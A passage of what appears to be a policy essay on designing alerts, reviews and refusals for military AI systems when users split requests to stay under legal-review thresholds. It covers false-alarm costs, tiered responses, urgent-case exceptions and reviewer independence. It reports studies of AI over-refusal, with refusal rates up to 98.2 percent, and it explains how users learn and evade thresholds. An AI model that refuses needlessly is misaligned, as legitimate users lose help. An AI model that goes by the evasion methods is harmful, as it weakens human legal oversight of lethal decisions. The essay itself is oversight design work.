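With a modest correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation over 36 days rises from 60 names to about 187. If the organisation kept its limit of 1,260, the honest checkpoint would exceed it about one time in six. If it raised the limit to about 1,640 to prevent these false alarms, a splitter would have to add nearly 16 names a day to reach it. Longer windows barely help, because the number needed never falls below 3*s*√*ρ*, or 15 a day, so the patient splitter who adds five a day would be safe indefinitely.

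The false alarms would also arrive all at once, when a surge made every unit busy and the lawyers had the least time. Comparing each unit with others in the same operation would help. If ten units triple their requests in the same week, none of them stands out, but a unit whose requests grow tenfold does. The comparison fails if the whole operation is splitting requests, so where the law depends on an absolute number, such as expected civilian deaths, the system should also alert at a fixed total.

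### What the false alarms would cost

False alarms would most obviously cause delay, and AI makes that delay more noticeable. Waldman and Paradis (2022) write in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* that an American strike planned in the normal way typically needs at least 24 hours of preparation, and that the targeting manual allows for up to ten days. A half-hour legal review adds little to that timetable. But Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Iran war, saying that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. A half-hour review adds only 5 percent to the wait if an analyst needs ten hours to compile a list, but it is nearly all of the wait if an AI system compiles the list in a minute.

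False alarms would also take up lawyers' time. About 5,000 lawyers serve on active duty in the American uniformed services, while GenAI.mil alone has 3 million users. If one user in a thousand triggered an alert each day and each alert took a lawyer 20 minutes, the 3,000 alerts would take 1,000 hours a day, or the full working day of 125 lawyers.

Commanders and politicians already argue about how military lawyers spend their time. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of military legal offices, complaining that they had pulled lawyers away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count" (TAG24, *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*). *Pentagon's use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (Novelly, 2026) reports bipartisan support for a separate inquiry into the Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs.

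The military has already struggled to review a large volume of reports. During the campaign against the Islamic State, the officers who assessed reports of civilian casualties processed hundreds a day, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). They were fairly junior and had little formal training and little guidance on how thoroughly to investigate each report. Some of the evidence was on networks they couldn't use. They were reviewing past strikes rather than requests to an AI system, but a legal office that received hundreds of alerts a day would probably cope no better.

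Overloaded reviewers may start approving alerts without reading them. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, a survey of pharmacists, cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert during a visit. If that rate held, the sixth alert would be about a sixth as likely to be accepted as the first.

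A doctor may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because there is a good reason for the prescription, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, so an override doesn't prove that the doctor wasn't paying attention. There is some direct evidence of fatigue, but it is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance at a single point in time, so the study can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

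At worst, false alarms lead people to stop using the tool that has the checks. A review of patient monitors, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that looked at alerts, and staff had sometimes deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. An analyst tired of alerts could use an AI model on another network, compile the list by hand or ask a colleague to do it. The organisation would then lose both the record and the review.

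Something similar may have happened with American airstrikes. A strike in self-defence can skip the usual targeting process, including its legal review. Waldman and Paradis cite an Air Force officer who told the New York Times that self-defence strikes made up about 80 percent of American sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. That is one officer's estimate, and it doesn't show how many of the self-defence claims were genuine. But in 2017, special operations troops reportedly used this route to bomb a dam on a "do not strike" list, to the surprise of the headquarters that was supposed to be directing the air war.

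### Five responses, mildest first

The banking record is a good reason to make the first response to an alert a mild one. FinCEN doesn't require a bank to report a customer merely because his deposits are near the threshold, and the IRS did the most harm when it seized people's money because of a pattern in their deposits. An alert should open a review, and nobody should treat it as proof that the requester was trying to evade review.

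The military already has a model for this in its civilian casualty assessments. According to a longer study by RAND, an assessment can start automatically, without a commander's order. Staff first check basic facts, such as whether American forces were operating in the area. If questions remain, they compile a fuller assessment, and a commander may then order a formal investigation. Most of the effort goes to cases that the first check doesn't resolve, although RAND found that the assessments varied widely in quality.

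An AI system should first record the alert, with the combined requests and the rule they triggered. This does not delay the requester. A record is probably enough when a unit goes slightly over its limit on one busy day, and a reviewer can consult it later if the unit keeps doing so.

If the total keeps rising, the system can ask the analyst what the requests are for. An honest analyst can usually answer in a sentence. The system should let her type it rather than choose from a menu, because people in a hurry tend to pick the first item. Someone could lie, as Dennis Hastert did to his bank, but an investigator can check a false answer. If this step settled nine out of ten of the 3,000 daily alerts in the earlier example, 300 would remain, and reviewing them would take about 13 lawyers instead of 125.

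Those 300 should go to a legal adviser as a combined set, with the stated purpose attached. The lawyer would then see the requests together but would have no new power. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, lawyers review proposed targets and identify legal considerations, but the commander decides whether to strike.

Pausing is a much bigger step because somebody has to wait. It makes sense when the next action would be hard to reverse and there is a particular reason for concern, such as when parts of a request come back separately after a lawyer has rejected the whole. The pause should have a time limit and cover only the related requests, not everything the analyst is doing. If no lawyer answers within an hour, say, the question should go to a more senior one. If the requests went through automatically instead, anyone could avoid review by sending them when the legal office was busy.

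Refusal should be the last resort, partly because AI models are bad at judging when to refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on questions about military law and found few refusals, but those refusals tended to involve serious matters, such as the treatment of detainees, and left the person to carry on without help. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces, many of them about violence or weapons, and found refusal rates as high as 98.2 percent. It recommends military models that never refuse.

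That recommendation makes more sense for single requests than for combined ones. A model given only one small request has little basis for refusing it, and refusing on a guess will annoy honest users. But if a lawyer has read the whole set of requests and found that it would be unlawful, the platform should be able to stop answering, whichever model it uses. The refusal would rest on a named person's decision, which the commander could challenge.

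### Urgent and routine work

Some requests are too urgent for the system even to ask their purpose first. In 2018, about 40 American special operations troops in Syria held off 500 attackers overnight with the help of airstrikes, and none of the Americans was hurt. An AI system that made them justify their requests first would have been dangerous. In such cases, the system should answer at once and send the combined requests for review afterwards.

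The review has to be automatic, or people will have a strong incentive to call their requests urgent. Waldman and Paradis make this argument about airstrikes. They accept that troops must sometimes skip the normal process, but object that nothing discourages troops from skipping it routinely. They propose an independent audit of every strike that bypasses the process, with a lighter audit if the troops followed more of it. They cite an Israeli Supreme Court ruling that required an independent investigation after each targeted killing, and suggest that people take more care when they know someone will check their work.

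An organisation could also track how often each unit says its requests are urgent. A unit that calls 80 percent of its requests urgent may be in constant danger, but someone should check whether it is.

For routine work, by contrast, a lawyer could approve the checkpoint's requests in advance for the next 90 days, with a limit of 60 names a day, taken only from travellers' documents. The approval should cover this purpose, not the whole unit, so that it wouldn't apply if staff began sending the names to people who choose targets. It should also fit on a page, or lawyers may neglect it as banks have neglected their exemptions.

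The expiry date matters because someone could use a standing approval as cover for unrelated requests. The checkpoint may close or the unit may get a new job, and without an expiry date nobody would have to check whether the approval still applies. Until then, the system should keep recording the requests, and end the approval early if they stop looking like checkpoint work.

### Who should know, and who should review?

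A bank can't tell a customer that it has reported him, but that rule would be a poor default for military alerts. Most people who trigger an alert will be colleagues doing their jobs, and they can often explain their requests in a minute. They should know that the requests have gone to a lawyer, and be able to add that explanation.

The system should not warn the user when the record already suggests deliberate evasion, because a warning would give the person time to agree on a story with others or move to another tool. The reviewer has to decide whether this exception applies before the system asks about purpose, since the question itself reveals the alert. Users will also learn where the limit is if an alert always appears at the 51st name, so some checks should happen later and without an on-screen message.

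The unit's own lawyer is usually the best person to review an ordinary alert, because she knows the operation, but she is less suited to the task if the evidence points to her own commander. Her position has also become less comfortable since February 2025, when the administration removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes Hegseth saying that he wanted lawyers who didn't "attempt to be roadblocks". A junior lawyer might reasonably wonder whether she would be seen as a roadblock for pausing a general's request.

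Alerts that suggest deliberate evasion should go to a review office outside the requester's command. That office should also get a copy of every other alert and re-examine a random sample of those the local lawyers closed. This would protect the local lawyers too, since they could tell their commanders that someone else was going to read the file. The office would not be fully independent, because it would still belong to the same department and answer to the same secretary.

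### Finding out which alerts were useful

Treasury now says it wants banks to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (official quoted in FinCEN, 2025), but banks rarely learn which of their reports were valuable. A military organisation could more easily learn which alerts were useful, because it can question the requester and the lawyer and examine the eventual operation.

The share of alerts that lawyers approve is a poor measure of how well the alerts work, because it would be high if the alerts were useless, if the requests were large and lawful, or if nobody was reading the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation* recommends looking at several measures together, including how many alerts each person receives, how quickly people respond, the reasons they give for overriding an alert, and what happened afterwards. For legal review, the most informative measure may be whether the lawyer changed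 anything, for example by removing names from a list or asking for better evidence.

Some faulty alerts will be easy to fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital warning that appeared whenever doctors opened a patient's medication list before pharmacists had finished with it. The military equivalent might be an alert that appears every time a new shift reopens the previous shift's list. Removing alerts like these can make people take the others more seriously. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that staff at one medical centre accepted the system more readily after the centre cut its alerts by 75 percent.

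None of this shows how much splitting the system missed. To estimate that, testers could plant split requests that should trigger a review. If they planted 20 in a month and the reviewers caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Planted requests would also show whether lawyers were reading what they approved.

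Someone has to be responsible for this work. RAND found that the Pentagon had not assigned anyone to analyse its civilian casualty assessments together for patterns of failure, so journalists did it instead.

### Would this stop commanders from acting?

Many military lawyers would object to any new reason to hesitate. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) examines a group of them who believe that two decades of fighting insurgents left American forces with habits that would be fatal in a war with China. Two of the most influential, Charles Pede and Peter Hayden, wrote that in training exercises, a brief pause over who could authorise a 500-pound bomb had meant "a missed enemy formation, or worse, a formation of dead American soldiers". Members of the group also complain that low civilian casualty thresholds send decisions to a higher level, much as a review threshold does.

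An enemy with its own AI systems wouldn't wait for an American legal review. General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said he had always had a lawyer beside him at the map, but that in a future war "you're not going to have 30 seconds" to stand around it (Breaking Defense, 2021).

The objection is strong against pausing or refusing a request, but much weaker against recording it or reviewing it later, which don't delay anyone. It also applies mainly to combat. Most splitting would involve lists, plans and intelligence files that staff build up over days, where an hour's delay is acceptable. The commanders in Pede and Hayden's example hesitated because they weren't sure who had the authority to decide. A system that displayed the running total and the name of the person who had to approve the request might save them some time.

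Commanders also have a selfish reason to want the alert. Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law sets no explicit limits on where the military may use AI in choosing targets, but it holds commanders responsible for the result. A commander whose staff have assembled a strike from small requests may not know what the requests add up to, but she will still be responsible for the strike.

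Speed isn't always worth its drawbacks, either. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders in the Iran war had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military success. That is one analyst's view of a war that hasn't ended, and it doesn't make delay any safer for a platoon under fire.

The reply therefore doesn't cover a case where jamming cuts a unit off from its lawyers during a battle. The system should then answer rather than go silent, and keep the record on the unit's own equipment until the connection returns. It will sometimes help with an attack that a lawyer would have stopped.
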